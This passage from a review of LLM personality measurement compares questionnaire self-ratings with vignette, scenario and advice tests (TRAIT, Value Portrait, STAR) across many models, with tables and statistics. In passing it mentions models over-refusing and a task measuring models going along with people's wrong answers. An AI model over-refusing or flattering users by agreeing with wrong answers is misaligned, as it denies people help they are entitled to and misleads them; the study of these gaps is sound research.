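| GLM4 | 3.80 / 5.0 | 4.11 / 5.0 | 3.12 / 4.0 | 4.00 / 5.0 | 2.25 / 2.5 |
| Qwen-turbo | 4.00 / 5.0 | 4.00 / 5.0 | 3.33 / 4.0 | 4.56 / 4.5 | 2.14 / 1.5 |
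| Llama3-8B | 3.10 / 4.0 | 3.44 / 5.0 | 3.00 / 4.0 | 3.56 / 4.0 | 3.00 / 2.0 |
| Llama3-70B | 3.70 / 4.0 | 4.78 / 5.0 | 3.00 / 4.0 | 4.89 / 4.0 | 1.50 / 3.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.10 / 4.5 | 3.44 / 5.0 | 3.00 / 5.0 | 3.33 / 4.5 | 3.00 / 1.5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3.33 / 3.5 | 4.88 / 5.0 | 2.14 / 4.0 | 4.56 / 4.5 | 1.86 / 2.0 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 4.00 / 5.0 | 4.56 / 5.0 | 4.25 / 4.0 | 4.56 / 4.5 | 1.25 / 1.5 |

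The paper's main example is Mixtral-8x7B. In the text, Li, Huang and colleagues give its extraversion as 2.14 on the questionnaire and 5 on the vignette, and conclude that the model shows opposite traits on the two tests. Their table gives 4.0 for the vignette, and the average printed under that column, 4.17, is correct only with that score. The model scores below the midpoint on the questionnaire and above it on the vignette with either figure, but the gap is about two points with the table's figure and nearly three with the text's.

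The paper does not report correlations between the two tests. The correlations in the next table, like the averages and gaps, are calculated from the nine models' scores above.

| Trait | Mean questionnaire score | Mean vignette score | Gap | Gap on a 0–100 scale | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.51 | 4.50 | +0.99 | +25 | .63 | .53 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.11 | 5.00 | +0.89 | +22 | undefined | undefined |
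| Extraversion | 3.15 | 4.17 | +1.02 | +25 | .11 | .02 |
| Agreeableness | 4.14 | 4.33 | +0.20 | +5 | −.01 | .05 |
| Neuroticism | 2.26 | 1.94 | −0.32 | −8 | −.13 | −.25 |

Models score about a point higher on the vignettes for openness, conscientiousness and extraversion. This seems to be partly because some models barely answered the questionnaire. ChatGPT, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B rated every extraversion statement 3, "neither agree nor disagree", which is closer to a refusal than to a description of a moderately sociable character. The vignettes leave less room for neutrality because the prompt forbids replies that begin with "As an AI language model" or "I cannot".

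TRAIT showed a gap in the same direction for conscientiousness but in the opposite direction for extraversion. Differences between the situations may explain this. Judging from the replies printed in the vignette paper, its extraversion vignette puts the respondent at a party of strangers, waiting for a friend. Introducing oneself to a few people is an obvious way to cope, and it counts as extraverted. In TRAIT, the choice is often between a sociable suggestion and a more practical one.

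Only openness has a sizeable rank correlation, .63, but with nine models a correlation must reach about .70 to be significant at the 5% level. No correlation can be computed for conscientiousness because every model scores 5.0 on the vignette. The respondent notices a strange smell and a mist in a corridor, and almost any sensible reply is to get out and alert someone, so the vignette cannot distinguish between the models.

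The other correlations are fragile because each vignette score comes from a single reply. Llama3-70B has the second-lowest neuroticism score on the questionnaire but the highest on the vignette, which is about a friend who is slower than usual to respond. One slightly worried reply is enough to produce this reversal. Replacing Mixtral-8x7B's 4.0 for extraversion with the 5 given in the text changes the Spearman correlation for that trait from +.11 to −.35.

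The scoring is also uncertain. Li, Huang and colleagues measured agreement between the two raters with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. The overall value was .86. High agreement is fairly easy to reach here because replies to the neuroticism vignette nearly always get low ratings and replies to the others nearly always get high ones. The kappa is therefore weak evidence that the raters would put the nine models in the same order on one trait. The half-point scores show that the raters disagreed on at least 13 of the 45 replies, and two models often differ by only half a point. GPT-4 and Llama3-70B also rated their own replies.

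### Agreement statement by statement

Ai and colleagues started with 12 models and dropped seven. Five gave unusable questionnaire answers, such as the same number for every statement. The other two, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, were less consistent across positively and negatively worded statements than any of the 16 people in a comparison group. That left GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, ChatGLM3 and two sizes of Vicuna, an open chatbot based on Llama. The results therefore describe the models whose questionnaire answers looked most like a person's.

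Each model rated the 180 statements under five different instructions, ten times each. The researchers averaged the valid ratings and rounded them to whole numbers. They then compared each rating with the model's answer to the matching situation, using four measures:

- The Spearman correlation shows whether the statements a model rates highest are also those whose matching action it rates highest.
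- The mean difference is the average distance between the two answers in a pair, on the seven-point scale.
- The share of consistent pairs is the percentage in which the two answers differ by no more than 1.
- Cosine similarity treats the two sets of 180 answers as vectors and measures the angle between them:

cosine = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (√Σ xᵢ² × √Σ yᵢ²),

where xᵢ is the rating of statement i and yᵢ is the answer to its situation. The value runs from −1 to 1. If all the answers lie between 1 and 7, however, it cannot fall below .28, which happens when one set is half 1s and half 7s and the other is its exact reverse. Four of the five models have lower values than that, so the researchers must have shifted the answers first, probably by subtracting the midpoint of 4.

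| Respondent | Cosine | Spearman | Mean difference | Consistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .52 | .56 | 1.02 | 78.9% |
| ChatGLM3 | .24 | .23 | 1.58 | 47.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | .17 | .19 | 1.74 | 50.6% |
| Vicuna-13B | .08 | .07 | 1.57 | 52.8% |
| Vicuna-33B | .18 | .06 | 1.68 | 52.2% |
| 16 people, average | .76 | .78 | 0.69 | 84.7% |
| 16 people, least consistent | .61 | .66 | 1.08 | 73.8% |

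For four of the five models, questionnaire answers match answers to situations far less closely than they do for people. With 180 pairs, a correlation has to reach about .15 to differ significantly from zero, and both Vicuna models' correlations are lower than that. The fifth model, GPT-4, has a lower correlation than every person, but its mean difference and its share of consistent pairs fall within the human range.

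As a baseline for the last two columns, two sets of answers drawn at random from 1 to 7 would be within one point of each other in 39% of pairs and differ by 2.29 points on average. The weaker models do better, at around 50% and 1.6 points, but answers that cluster near the middle of the scale would produce similar figures even if the two sets were unrelated.

Noise in the questionnaire answers explains very little of the weak agreement. GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to the questionnaire statements that Ai and colleagues used for this check had a reliability of .88, and correcting for it raises the model's correlation only from .19 to .20. They report no reliability for the situation answers, which come from a single instruction wording. If that reliability were as low as .50, correcting for both would still raise the correlation only to about .29. A preference for action A or B could also lower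 agreement, and Ai and colleagues don't mention swapping the two.

The human average of .78 is higher than the correlations of around .5 that are usual for scenario tests in people, but the two figures measure different things. The usual correlation compares many people on one trait, while Ai and colleagues compare 180 statements within one respondent. Someone who is punctual but dislikes parties can easily show that contrast in both tests when the situations nearly repeat the statements. Because it compares individual statements, the study contains no trait scores and can't show whether the two formats put models in the same order. It does show that GPT-3.5-turbo, for example, often rates a statement one way and a situation that closely paraphrases it another way. Both tests use the same seven-point scale, so the study avoids the difference between averaging ratings and counting choices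 that complicates the TRAIT comparison.

### The order of traits within a model

A later study, *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2026), used tests less like a questionnaire. It gave 18 models personality questionnaires and tasks drawn from psychology experiments. The self-reports rarely predicted behaviour in the tasks, and when they did, the relationship was often the opposite of what human psychology would lead us to expect. Song and colleagues criticise earlier studies, including one by Ai and colleagues, for using items that nobody had independently shown to measure the trait, or tasks too similar to a questionnaire. Ai and colleagues had reviewers confirm that each situation matched its statement, but they did not check whether people with more of a trait choose the matching action, which is the kind of evidence Value Portrait provides.

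Song and colleagues tested eight open models, two each from the Gemma3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families. The models took the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI-44) and a ten-item version (BFI-10). They also took the 40-item and 21-item versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40 and PVQ-21), in which respondents rate how much a described person is like them. Both versions cover ten basic values, such as power, benevolence and tradition. The researchers presented the answer scale to each model in both directions and averaged the results.

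They used probabilities for the replies. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because that number is tiny, researchers take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. If the tokens in a three-token reply have probabilities of .5, .2 and .1, the reply has a probability of .01, and the natural logarithm of that is −4.6. A logarithm closer to zero means a more probable reply.

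The trait score averages these logarithms in two steps, first over the replies that count towards the trait within each query, and then over the queries:

score(trait) = mean over queries [ mean over the trait's replies to that query of log P(reply | query) ].

In an invented example, one query has two agreeable replies with values of −180 and −200, and another has one agreeable reply with a value of −150. The first query averages −190, so the agreeableness score is (−190 − 150) / 2 = −170. Averaging all three replies would give −176.7, because the first query would count twice.

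These scores have no common scale across models. Gemma3-4B's Big Five scores are all below −300 and Qwen3-235B's are all above −155, but this doesn't mean that Qwen3-235B is higher in every trait. The study therefore tests whether a model's traits come in the same order on the questionnaire and in the replies. It can't test whether the two methods give the same trait levels or rank the models in the same order. The table shows Spearman correlations between the two trait orders, over five traits or ten values.

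| Model | BFI-44 and BFI-10 | Replies and BFI-44 | Replies and BFI-10 | PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 | Replies and PVQ-40 | Replies and PVQ-21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 1.00 | .30 | .30 | .88 | .10 | .24 |
| Gemma3-27B | .70 | −.50 | −.80 | .94 | .26 | .34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .92 | .41 | .67 | .46 | .45 | .40 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | .90 | .70 | .90 | .90 | .72 | .64 |
| Qwen3-30B | .89 | −.50 | −.67 | .85 | −.08 | −.10 |
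| Qwen3-235B | .21 | .90 | .05 | .67 | .52 | .46 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | .67 | .60 | .36 | .42 | .26 | −.11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | .90 | .20 | .10 | .81 | .27 | .36 |
| Average | .77 | .26 | .11 | .74 | .31 | .28 |

Two questionnaires on the same subject usually agree with each other but agree much less with the replies, and the difference is statistically significant for both personality and values. Song and colleagues also divided each reply's log-probability by its length, since long replies automatically get lower totals. The average correlations with the two value questionnaires then fell from .31 and .28 to −.04 and −.16, so whether the replies agree with those questionnaires at all depends on the scoring rule. Correlations with the Big Five questionnaires changed less, from .26 to .17 for BFI-44 and from .11 to .14 for BFI-10. The questionnaires still agreed with each other better than with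 the replies.

The paper prints each model's trait scores, so we can calculate which traits change. The next table gives each trait's average rank among the five, where 1 is the highest.

| Trait | Average place on BFI-44 | Average place in the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Openness | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Extraversion | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Neuroticism | 5.0 | 4.1 |

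Neuroticism is the lowest-scoring trait on the questionnaire for all eight models, and in the replies for six of them. The average correlation across the Big Five is .26, but it drops to about zero without neuroticism. Most of the agreement therefore comes from neuroticism scoring lowest with both methods.

Extraversion ranks higher in the replies than on the questionnaire for seven of the eight models. The vignettes in the study by Li, Huang and colleagues also gave higher extraversion scores than questionnaires, but TRAIT gave lower ones. Conscientiousness never ranks higher in the replies, although both TRAIT and the vignettes gave it higher scores than questionnaires did. Openness has the same average rank in the replies and on the questionnaire, although individual models differ. Among the values, hedonism ranks lower and power ranks higher in the replies than on PVQ-40 for every model.

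Song and colleagues report a second measure, NDCG, which comes from search engine evaluation and gives the most weight to the top of a list. For the Big Five, it averages .89 between the two questionnaires and .76 and .69 between the replies and each questionnaire. These last two figures are close to the .74 that a random order of five traits would average under the paper's formula. For values, the figures are .81 and .80, clearly above the random score of .59 for ten items. Dividing by length lowers them to .55 and .54.

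Some of the disagreement could come from noise in the reply scores. Qwen2.5-7B scores −167.8 for agreeableness, −167.9 for extraversion and −168.8 for conscientiousness, so a change of about one point could reorder these three traits. The agreement between two questionnaires gives an idea of how repeatable the questionnaire orders are, but there is no second set of queries to show how repeatable the reply orders are.

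The links between replies and traits are also uncertain. About 46 people rated each reply, and with that many raters, an unrelated trait would reach a correlation of .30 by chance roughly 2% of the time. Across 520 replies and five traits, chance would produce about 55 links, compared with the 228 in the dataset. For the ten values, it would produce about 110, compared with 286. These are rough upper estimates, since they assume that no reply has a real connection with any trait.

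Some of the links do hold up in people, however. Song and colleagues repeatedly set aside a fifth of the human participants, worked out the links from the rest, and found that the questionnaire scores of those set aside predicted which replies they identified with, for both values and traits (p = .001). So the replies and the questionnaires have something in common, at least in people, and it carries over weakly to these models.

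### When a model can tell what an item measures

Questionnaire answers are also more consistent within each trait than the replies are. On BFI-44, the trait a statement belongs to accounts for an average of 49% of the variation in a model's ratings, against 9% for random groupings of the statements. In the replies, the trait accounts for no more variation than random groupings would. The inconsistency in the replies resembles TRAIT's results for agreeableness, where a model's choices in five scenarios written from one description often split three to two.

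Song and colleagues suggest that it is easy to tell which trait a questionnaire statement measures. "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" is plainly about agreeableness, whereas a Value Portrait item linked to the same trait is about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend. When they asked the models whether an item measured a given trait, the average F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses, was .83 for BFI-44 and .09 for Value Portrait. A model that recognises the trait can answer all the statements about it consistently, and can choose answers that look good.

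To test this explanation, the researchers rewrote the statements to hide the trait. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the rewritten BFI-44, the share of variation explained by the trait fell from 49% to 24%, and it fell in all eight models. On PVQ-40 it fell from 53% to 43%, but in only five models, and the decrease was not significant (p = .078).

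The results call for caution because summed log-probabilities depend heavily on the length of a reply, which may hide a trait pattern. Rewriting may also have changed what the statements measure, since someone who keeps a conversation going after everyone else has finished could be inconsiderate as well as sociable. But average agreement between the questionnaire scores and the replies rose after rewriting for both personality and values, and it should have fallen if rewriting had merely spoiled the statements.

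## STAR: advice scenarios written from questionnaire statements

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, present STAR (Situational Testing of Advisory Recommendations), a framework in which each situation is based on one questionnaire statement. Song and colleagues instead took their queries from real users, so only people's earlier ratings linked a reply to a trait. STAR also avoids the change of role that complicates TRAIT, because the model rates statements about the advice it tends to give and, separately, gives advice.

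The study comes mainly from Google Research and covers 25 models from nine developers, from very small open models to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. Its main question is whether models recommend what people would recommend. It also compares ratings with recommendations, and the human answers make the results of that comparison easier to interpret than those of the earlier studies.

### From 332 statements to 2,262 scenarios

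STAR does not use the Big Five. Its four traits come from a list of 15 that psychologists group under emotional intelligence:

- Empathy includes imagining other people's feelings and considering several points of view.
- Emotion regulation includes reframing stressful thoughts and holding back emotional expression.
- Assertiveness includes setting boundaries and challenging authority.
- Impulsiveness includes acting without thinking and putting the present before the future.

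Taubenfeld and colleagues collected 332 statements on these traits from 12 questionnaires. Removing duplicates and filler items, which disguise a questionnaire's purpose, left 260.

They then turned each statement into a claim about advice. The empathy item "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a statement that begins "I recommend that" and advises an upset person to do the same. One reason was to make clear whose perspective counts. Suppose a user asks whether to help a friend study or get some sleep before an exam. Under the original wording, a model could take the user's perspective and recommend sleep, or the friend's and recommend helping.

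Some statements can't become advice, because nobody can sensibly recommend sweating when anxious, being able to tell when people lie, or being taken advantage of. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, reworded or rejected each of the 260 statements, and the researchers checked every result by hand and kept 155. Because the other 105 are missing, a model's average rating isn't comparable with published scores for people on the original questionnaires.

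Gemini 3 wrote 16 scenarios for each statement. Each is a message of up to four sentences from a user who wants advice, with two possible actions, one that fits the statement and one that goes against it. In one, a flash sale for a dream trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their work schedule or savings. The prompt also specified which action people should prefer, or called for a dilemma with no clear answer. STAR therefore deliberately includes many situations in which showing the trait is a bad idea.

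The researchers kept a scenario only if all three annotators agreed that it presented a real choice, that one action fit the statement and the other went against it, and that the actions were labelled correctly. To test whether the annotators were paying attention, the researchers gave them 100 scenarios paired with the wrong statements. The rejection rate rose from 8% to 87%, and the other 13 scenarios happened to fit their new statements.

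| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Statements collected | 332 |
| Left after removing duplicates and filler | 260 |
| Left after removing statements that can't become advice | 155 |
| Scenarios written, 16 per statement | 2,480 |
| Scenarios that all three annotators approved | 2,262 |
| Human judgments about the better action | 22,883 |

About ten people judged each of the 2,262 scenarios in Taubenfeld and colleagues' dataset. The abstract describes the dataset as having 23k scenarios, but that figure is the number of human judgments, which add up to 22,883 in the paper's breakdown by nationality. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers report about 2,300 scenarios and 23k annotations.

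### The Trait-Positive Rate

Models answer STAR's scenarios in their own words, under instructions to use at most two sentences, recommend exactly one of the two actions, and not avoid the question. Without these instructions, most models often replied that either action could be right.

A second model, the judge, then reads the user's message, the answer and short descriptions of the two actions, and identifies which action the answer recommends, if either. The judge is Gemini 3 Flash, which is also one of the 25 models under test. Taubenfeld and colleagues argue that it cannot favour its own model family, because it only matches answers to actions and does not grade them. They checked 100 of its decisions and agreed with all of them, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

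Each model answers each scenario 20 times. The score for the scenario is the Trait-Positive Rate:

Trait-Positive Rate = answers recommending the trait-showing action / answers the judge could match to an action × 100.

In an invented example, a model answers the Iceland scenario 20 times. It recommends booking in 17 answers and waiting in two, and the judge can't match the last one, so that answer is left out. Booking is the impulsive action, so the rate is 17 / 19, or 89%. If a statement runs against its trait, such as a recommendation to think before acting, the action that contradicts the statement counts as showing the trait. In the actual tests, the judge failed to match about 4% of answers, and 99% of the scenarios had at least ten usable answers.

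The human Trait-Positive Rate comes from ten annotators, who judged which action was better in each scenario. A "neutral" answer counted as half a vote for each action. If five choose booking, four choose waiting and one is neutral, the rate is 55%.

STAR's 20 answers could show a mild preference, unlike TRAIT's single high-or-low choice, but they rarely do. Even when people split evenly, a model's 20 answers agree with each other more than 90% of the time on average, so most scenarios score close to 0 or 100.

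### Ratings beside recommendations

The models rated their agreement with the reworded statements from 1 to 7. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared each model's average rating for a trait with its average Trait-Positive Rate on the scenarios written from the same statements. They used only scenarios with less than 70% human agreement. At least 80% of annotators agreed on 1,348 of the 2,262 scenarios, so fewer than 914 remained for the comparison across four traits.

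The paper singles out impulsiveness for a mismatch in level between the questionnaire and the scenarios. All 25 models rated themselves below 4, the midpoint of the scale, yet most of them advised the user to take the impulsive action more than half the time.

The size of this gap is hard to judge because a rate of 50% on the scenarios is not equivalent to a rating of 4. Across all scenarios, annotators chose the impulsive action and the empathetic action 42% of the time each. The figures for emotion regulation and assertiveness were about 48% and 49%. Gemini was probably asked to write some scenarios that favoured the trait and some that didn't, which would pull the average for any trait towards the middle. That is a more likely explanation for the similar rates than annotators being as impulsive as they are empathetic.

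The same thing seems to happen to the models. In the plot of all scenarios, their average self-ratings for the four traits range from about 2 to 6.5, or 17 to 92 on a 0–100 scale, while their Trait-Positive Rates range only from about 40% to 75%. A model that rates itself very low on impulsiveness would almost have to show a gap between its self-rating and its Trait-Positive Rate, unless it advised against quick action even where quick action is sensible.

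People's answers to the same scenarios are a better baseline than 50%. In each of the divided scenarios, the human rate is between 30% and 70%, so a model that averages a little over 50% may be no more impulsive than the annotators. The annotators chose actions but did not rate themselves on the statements, so the study has no human gap between ratings and choices to compare with the models' gap.

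The scenarios also include tradeoffs that the questionnaire statements leave out. A model can easily agree that people should think before acting, because the statement doesn't mention anything that might be lost by waiting. For the scenarios, Gemini's instructions called for a hard choice in which competing pressures make both actions plausible. A model could agree with the general rule and still think that a particular user should seize an opportunity. The ratings may also be too low because of socially desirable responding.

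Some of the mismatch still looks real. In the Iceland scenario, all ten annotators advised waiting, but Grok 4 recommended booking at once and dismissed the unchecked schedule and savings as minor uncertainties. Like every other model, Grok 4 had rated itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale. The instruction to choose one action ruled out a compromise, such as using the five minutes to check the calendar, but the annotators chose between the same two actions.

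A model can also be less hasty than people. In another scenario, a colleague is spreading lies about the user's work, the user feels a strong urge to confront them immediately, and people in the office dislike conflict. Eight in ten annotators recommended confronting the colleague at once, but Gemini 3 Flash recommended letting it go.

### Which models score higher, and on which statements

Taubenfeld and colleagues also found that, within a trait, the ratings often failed to predict how the models ranked in the scenarios. They base this on a scatter plot with one point per model and describe the match only in words, which can't distinguish a correlation of .30 from one of zero. With 25 models, a correlation of about .40 would be statistically significant, so STAR can detect a moderate relationship better than the earlier paired studies could. This advantage is smaller than it appears because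 16 of the 25 models come from four developers (Google, xAI, Mistral AI and OpenAI).

The models may also differ too little for their order to be stable. The researchers took one answer per scenario from each of ten large models and measured what share recommended the same action. Even when people were evenly split, the average share was above 83%, compared with about 62% if each model had chosen by coin flip. If models from different companies mostly give the same advice, only a minority of scenarios can separate them, which would weaken any correlation between ratings and advice. The average Trait-Positive Rates on divided scenarios still vary, and the researchers report that even the leading models lean in different directions.

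The researchers also compared the two tests within each of the 25 models, plotting the model's rating of each statement against its average score on the scenarios written from that statement. If a model agrees more strongly with one statement than with another, its advice should follow the first more often. But the relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits higher ratings tended to go with lower scenario scores.

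The STAR paper takes the negative slopes as a sign that the ratings don't predict the advice, and warns against reading them as a stable reversal. Noise is part of the reason, because each statement has only about 15 approved scenarios, most of them scored near 0 or 100. Chance can move a statement's average by around 25 points in either direction, if the scenarios are independent and the true average is near 50. There are also only about 39 statements per trait, and when a model agrees strongly with nearly all of them, its ratings vary very little.

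Ai and colleagues found a much stronger statement-by-statement match for GPT-4. This may be partly because their situations often nearly repeated the statement, while STAR's scenarios add a reason to depart from it. The studies also used different models and different kinds of answer.

### When a scenario calls for the opposite

A model can have a general tendency and still make exceptions to it. Taubenfeld and colleagues give the example of a model that reports that it advises users to put the other person's perspective first. In one scenario, the other person's opinion is objectively harmful, and the model advises against it. This answer contradicts the model's rating, but a sensible adviser with the same tendency would also make that exception, so it would be a mistake to count the answer as evidence against the rating.

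The human answers help identify such cases. When nearly everyone chooses the same action, the situation has a socially accepted answer, which a model may give regardless of its own leaning. The researchers therefore left these scenarios out of the main comparison. When people are divided, there is no accepted answer to copy, so the model's choice is better evidence of its leaning.

Scenarios with high agreement among people are useful instead for testing whether a model shows a trait in appropriate situations. The researchers measured this "directional alignment" by counting how often a model's usual recommendation matched the human majority's. Small models often did barely better than chance. The leading models almost always matched people when all ten annotators agreed, but did so in only about 80% to 85% of the scenarios where agreement was between 80% and 90%.

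The divided scenarios also help test the idea, raised by Olaru and colleagues and shared by Li and colleagues, that scenario answers reflect knowledge of when a trait is useful more than the trait itself. If this fully explained the mismatch in STAR, ratings and advice should agree well once the scenarios with an obvious answer are removed. The relationship was weaker when the researchers included all the scenarios, as this explanation predicts, but it was still inconsistent on the divided ones, so knowledge of the accepted answer can't be the only cause.

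Ten annotators are too few to sort scenarios precisely. If people in general were evenly divided on a scenario, eight or more of the ten would still agree about 11% of the time. If 80% of people preferred one action, the ten would still split six to four or closer about 12% of the time, making the scenario look divided. The comparison will therefore still include some scenarios with an accepted answer. The annotators were also mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom, and a situation that has an accepted answer there may be a dilemma elsewhere.

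People can also disagree about a scenario for different reasons. Half of them may value caution and half boldness, in which case a model's choice gives some evidence of its own leaning. Or everyone may see two nearly equal options and choose almost at random. A model that always takes the same side in such a near tie could be responding to a detail of the wording, such as which action the user mentions first.

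### Advice and the model's own character

STAR's questionnaire and scenarios are both about advice. The model rates statements such as "I recommend that a person should think before acting", and then gives advice in a scenario. A questionnaire about character would ask whether the model itself thinks before acting. STAR's result might not carry over to that kind of rating, depending on what the rating is supposed to predict.

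There is no obvious reason to expect ratings of a model's own character to predict its advice better than STAR's ratings do, because each STAR statement concerns the same role as the scenarios written from it. This argument is plausible but untested, since the researchers compared the advice only with the reworded statements. Giving the same models both the original and reworded versions of the 155 statements would show which predicts the advice better.

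STAR has no data on how a model itself behaves. A model that advises users to be patient may not be patient itself during a long task. In *The Personality Illusion*, agreement between self-ratings and task behaviour was close to chance for small and medium-sized models and only modest for some of the largest. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for statements written about chatbot habits, such as refusing too much, except for wordiness.

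Those results point the same way as STAR's, but the breadth of the statements may matter more than whether they concern advice or character. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models two kinds of self-report before four tasks. The Big Five statements were general, such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious". The other statements named the task itself, such as an intention to flip cards carefully in a particular card game. They followed the Theory of Planned Behavior, which predicts what people do from their intentions, attitudes and sense of control.

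The researchers ran each model about 54 times with different settings and instructions and correlated its self-reports with its behaviour across those runs. The table shows average correlations for the best measure of each kind when the self-report and the task were in the same conversation.

| Task | Task-specific statements | Big Five statements |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | .67 | .06 to .07 |
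| Going along with other people's wrong answers | .47 | .06 to .07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | .22 | .06 to .07 |

The fourth task measured hidden bias, such as linking certain groups with stereotypes. On this task the specific statements had a correlation of −.59, so models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias tended to show more of it. This reversal had been predicted, because people who try hard to suppress a bias can show the same pattern. On the other three tasks, the specific statements had an average correlation of .40, which is within the range for people.

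These correlations can't be compared directly with STAR's. They are across runs of one model, so they don't show whether models that report more caution also act more cautiously. The models could also see their self-reports while doing the task. In separate conversations, the link between self-report and behaviour disappeared for going along with wrong answers and remained mainly for hidden bias and honesty, where behaviour depended less on the immediate conversation. STAR's scenario prompts contain only the user's message and the three instructions, so its models answered without seeing their ratings.

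By this standard, STAR's statements are specific about the role, since they concern advice, but general about the situation. "Think before acting" covers booking a trip, confronting a colleague and investing savings. Kocielnik and colleagues report that people's broad personality traits rarely correlate above .20 with a specific behaviour, while their stated intentions about that behaviour correlate with it at about .47. STAR averages over many scenarios, which should improve the match for a general statement because the peculiarities of single situations tend to cancel out. Its weak match between ratings and advice is therefore harder to attribute to breadth alone. Only a version with narrower statements, such as one about advising people on time-limited offers, could show how much breadth contributes.

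In a shorter account on Google Research's website, *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) write that the comparison suggests "potential limitations" of direct self-reports and that settling the debate about them is outside the scope of the work. The paper makes a stronger claim, describing self-reported values as poor predictors of the models' recommendations. The plots support that claim for advice in forced choices between two actions, although the strength of the relationship has not yet been measured. The website's more cautious wording fits the evidence better for self-ratings in general.

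## Base models and their tuned versions

STAR compares ratings with recommendations at one stage of a model's training. Researchers can also compare the two formats across stages. Developers use alignment tuning to change how a model behaves, so a useful trait test should score a base model and its tuned version differently where their behaviour differs. One argument for scenario tests is that they detect such changes and self-ratings miss them.

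Testing this takes four scores for each trait, because both the base model and its tuned version have to take both tests. With all four on the 0–100 scale, the quantity of interest is

difference in response = (tuned − base, scenario test) − (tuned − base, questionnaire).

No published study seems to have scored a whole set of base models and their tuned versions on both scenario tests and questionnaires. Lee and colleagues gave scenarios to many base and tuned models, and *The Personality Illusion* did the same with questionnaires. Only one pair of models, both from Mistral AI, was given both kinds of test.

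### Scenario scores before and after tuning

Lee and colleagues first compared five tuned models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, a Claude model, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct) with four base models. The tuned models scored higher on agreeableness (78.3 against 66.7) and conscientiousness (91.0 against 81.7), and lower on openness (56.3 against 67.8), extraversion (32.8 against 46.9) and the Dark Triad (9.3 against 27.0). The researchers suggest that safety tuning may explain the low Dark Triad scores.

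The groups also differ in ways other than tuning. Three of the five tuned models are commercial systems whose base versions nobody outside the company can test, and two of the base models have no tuned version in the other group. Comparing each base model with its own tuned version better separates the effect of tuning from these differences. The appendix names four model families for this comparison and lists TRAIT scores for 19 models. Each change below is calculated from those scores as the tuned model's score minus the base model's, averaged over the three prompts. The last column shows the average changes the paper reports.

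| Trait | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | OLMo | Average | Average in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −8.8 | −17.2 | −21.3 | +5.4 | −10.5 | −7.7 |
| Conscientiousness | +6.0 | +2.4 | +1.8 | +27.1 | +9.3 | +14.9 |
| Extraversion | −7.9 | −13.8 | −9.6 | −11.6 | −10.7 | −14.8 |
| Agreeableness | +23.0 | +5.1 | −1.4 | +11.0 | +9.4 | +12.9 |
| Neuroticism | +5.0 | +14.1 | +17.4 | −7.0 | +7.4 | −4.5 |
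| Psychopathy | −26.7 | −6.3 | −5.0 | −20.9 | −14.7 | −26.3 |
| Machiavellianism | −12.8 | −2.5 | −7.8 | −25.2 | −12.1 | −20.0 |
| Narcissism | −22.7 | −5.7 | −5.9 | −31.3 | −16.4 | −23.0 |

Conscientiousness rises in all four families, and extraversion and the three Dark Triad traits fall in all four. Agreeableness hardly changes in two. For most traits the calculated averages are smaller than the published ones but have the same sign.

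Neuroticism is the exception, rising in three of the four families and by 7.4 points on average, whereas the paper reports an average fall of 4.5. The choice of prompt can't explain this difference, because neuroticism rises on average under each of the three prompts (by 1.4, 9.9 and 11.0 points), but the choice of models might. If Tulu2-7B-DPO, another tuned version of Llama 2, replaces Llama-2-7B-chat and only the first prompt is used, the average change in neuroticism is −4.4, and the averages for the other seven traits come within about three points of the published ones. In a fifth pair in the appendix, Google's Gemma-2B and its tuned version, neuroticism rises by 3.1 points. Tuning may make models give more cautious advice, which TRAIT could score as neurotic, but nobody has checked this against the items.

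Tuning changed TRAIT scores much more when the base model's scores were close to 50, which is about what a model would score on every trait if it ignored the content of the options. The base OLMo-7B's eight scores lie between 40 and 61 and are 7 points from 50 on average. The average distance is 11 points for Llama-2-7B, 26 for Llama-3-8B and 27 for Mistral-7B. With tuning, scores changed by 17 and 14 points per trait in the OLMo and Llama-2 families, and by 8 or 9 in the other two.

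Some of the apparent change in character after tuning may therefore come from a model learning to read the options and answer the question. The base version of Llama-2-7B was not answering at random throughout, since it scored 76 for conscientiousness and 69 for openness, but its Dark Triad scores, all between 42 and 49, are hard to tell from guessing. The base versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B scored below 25 on all three Dark Triad traits, so a model can score low on these scenarios without alignment tuning.

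### Example answers and preference judgments

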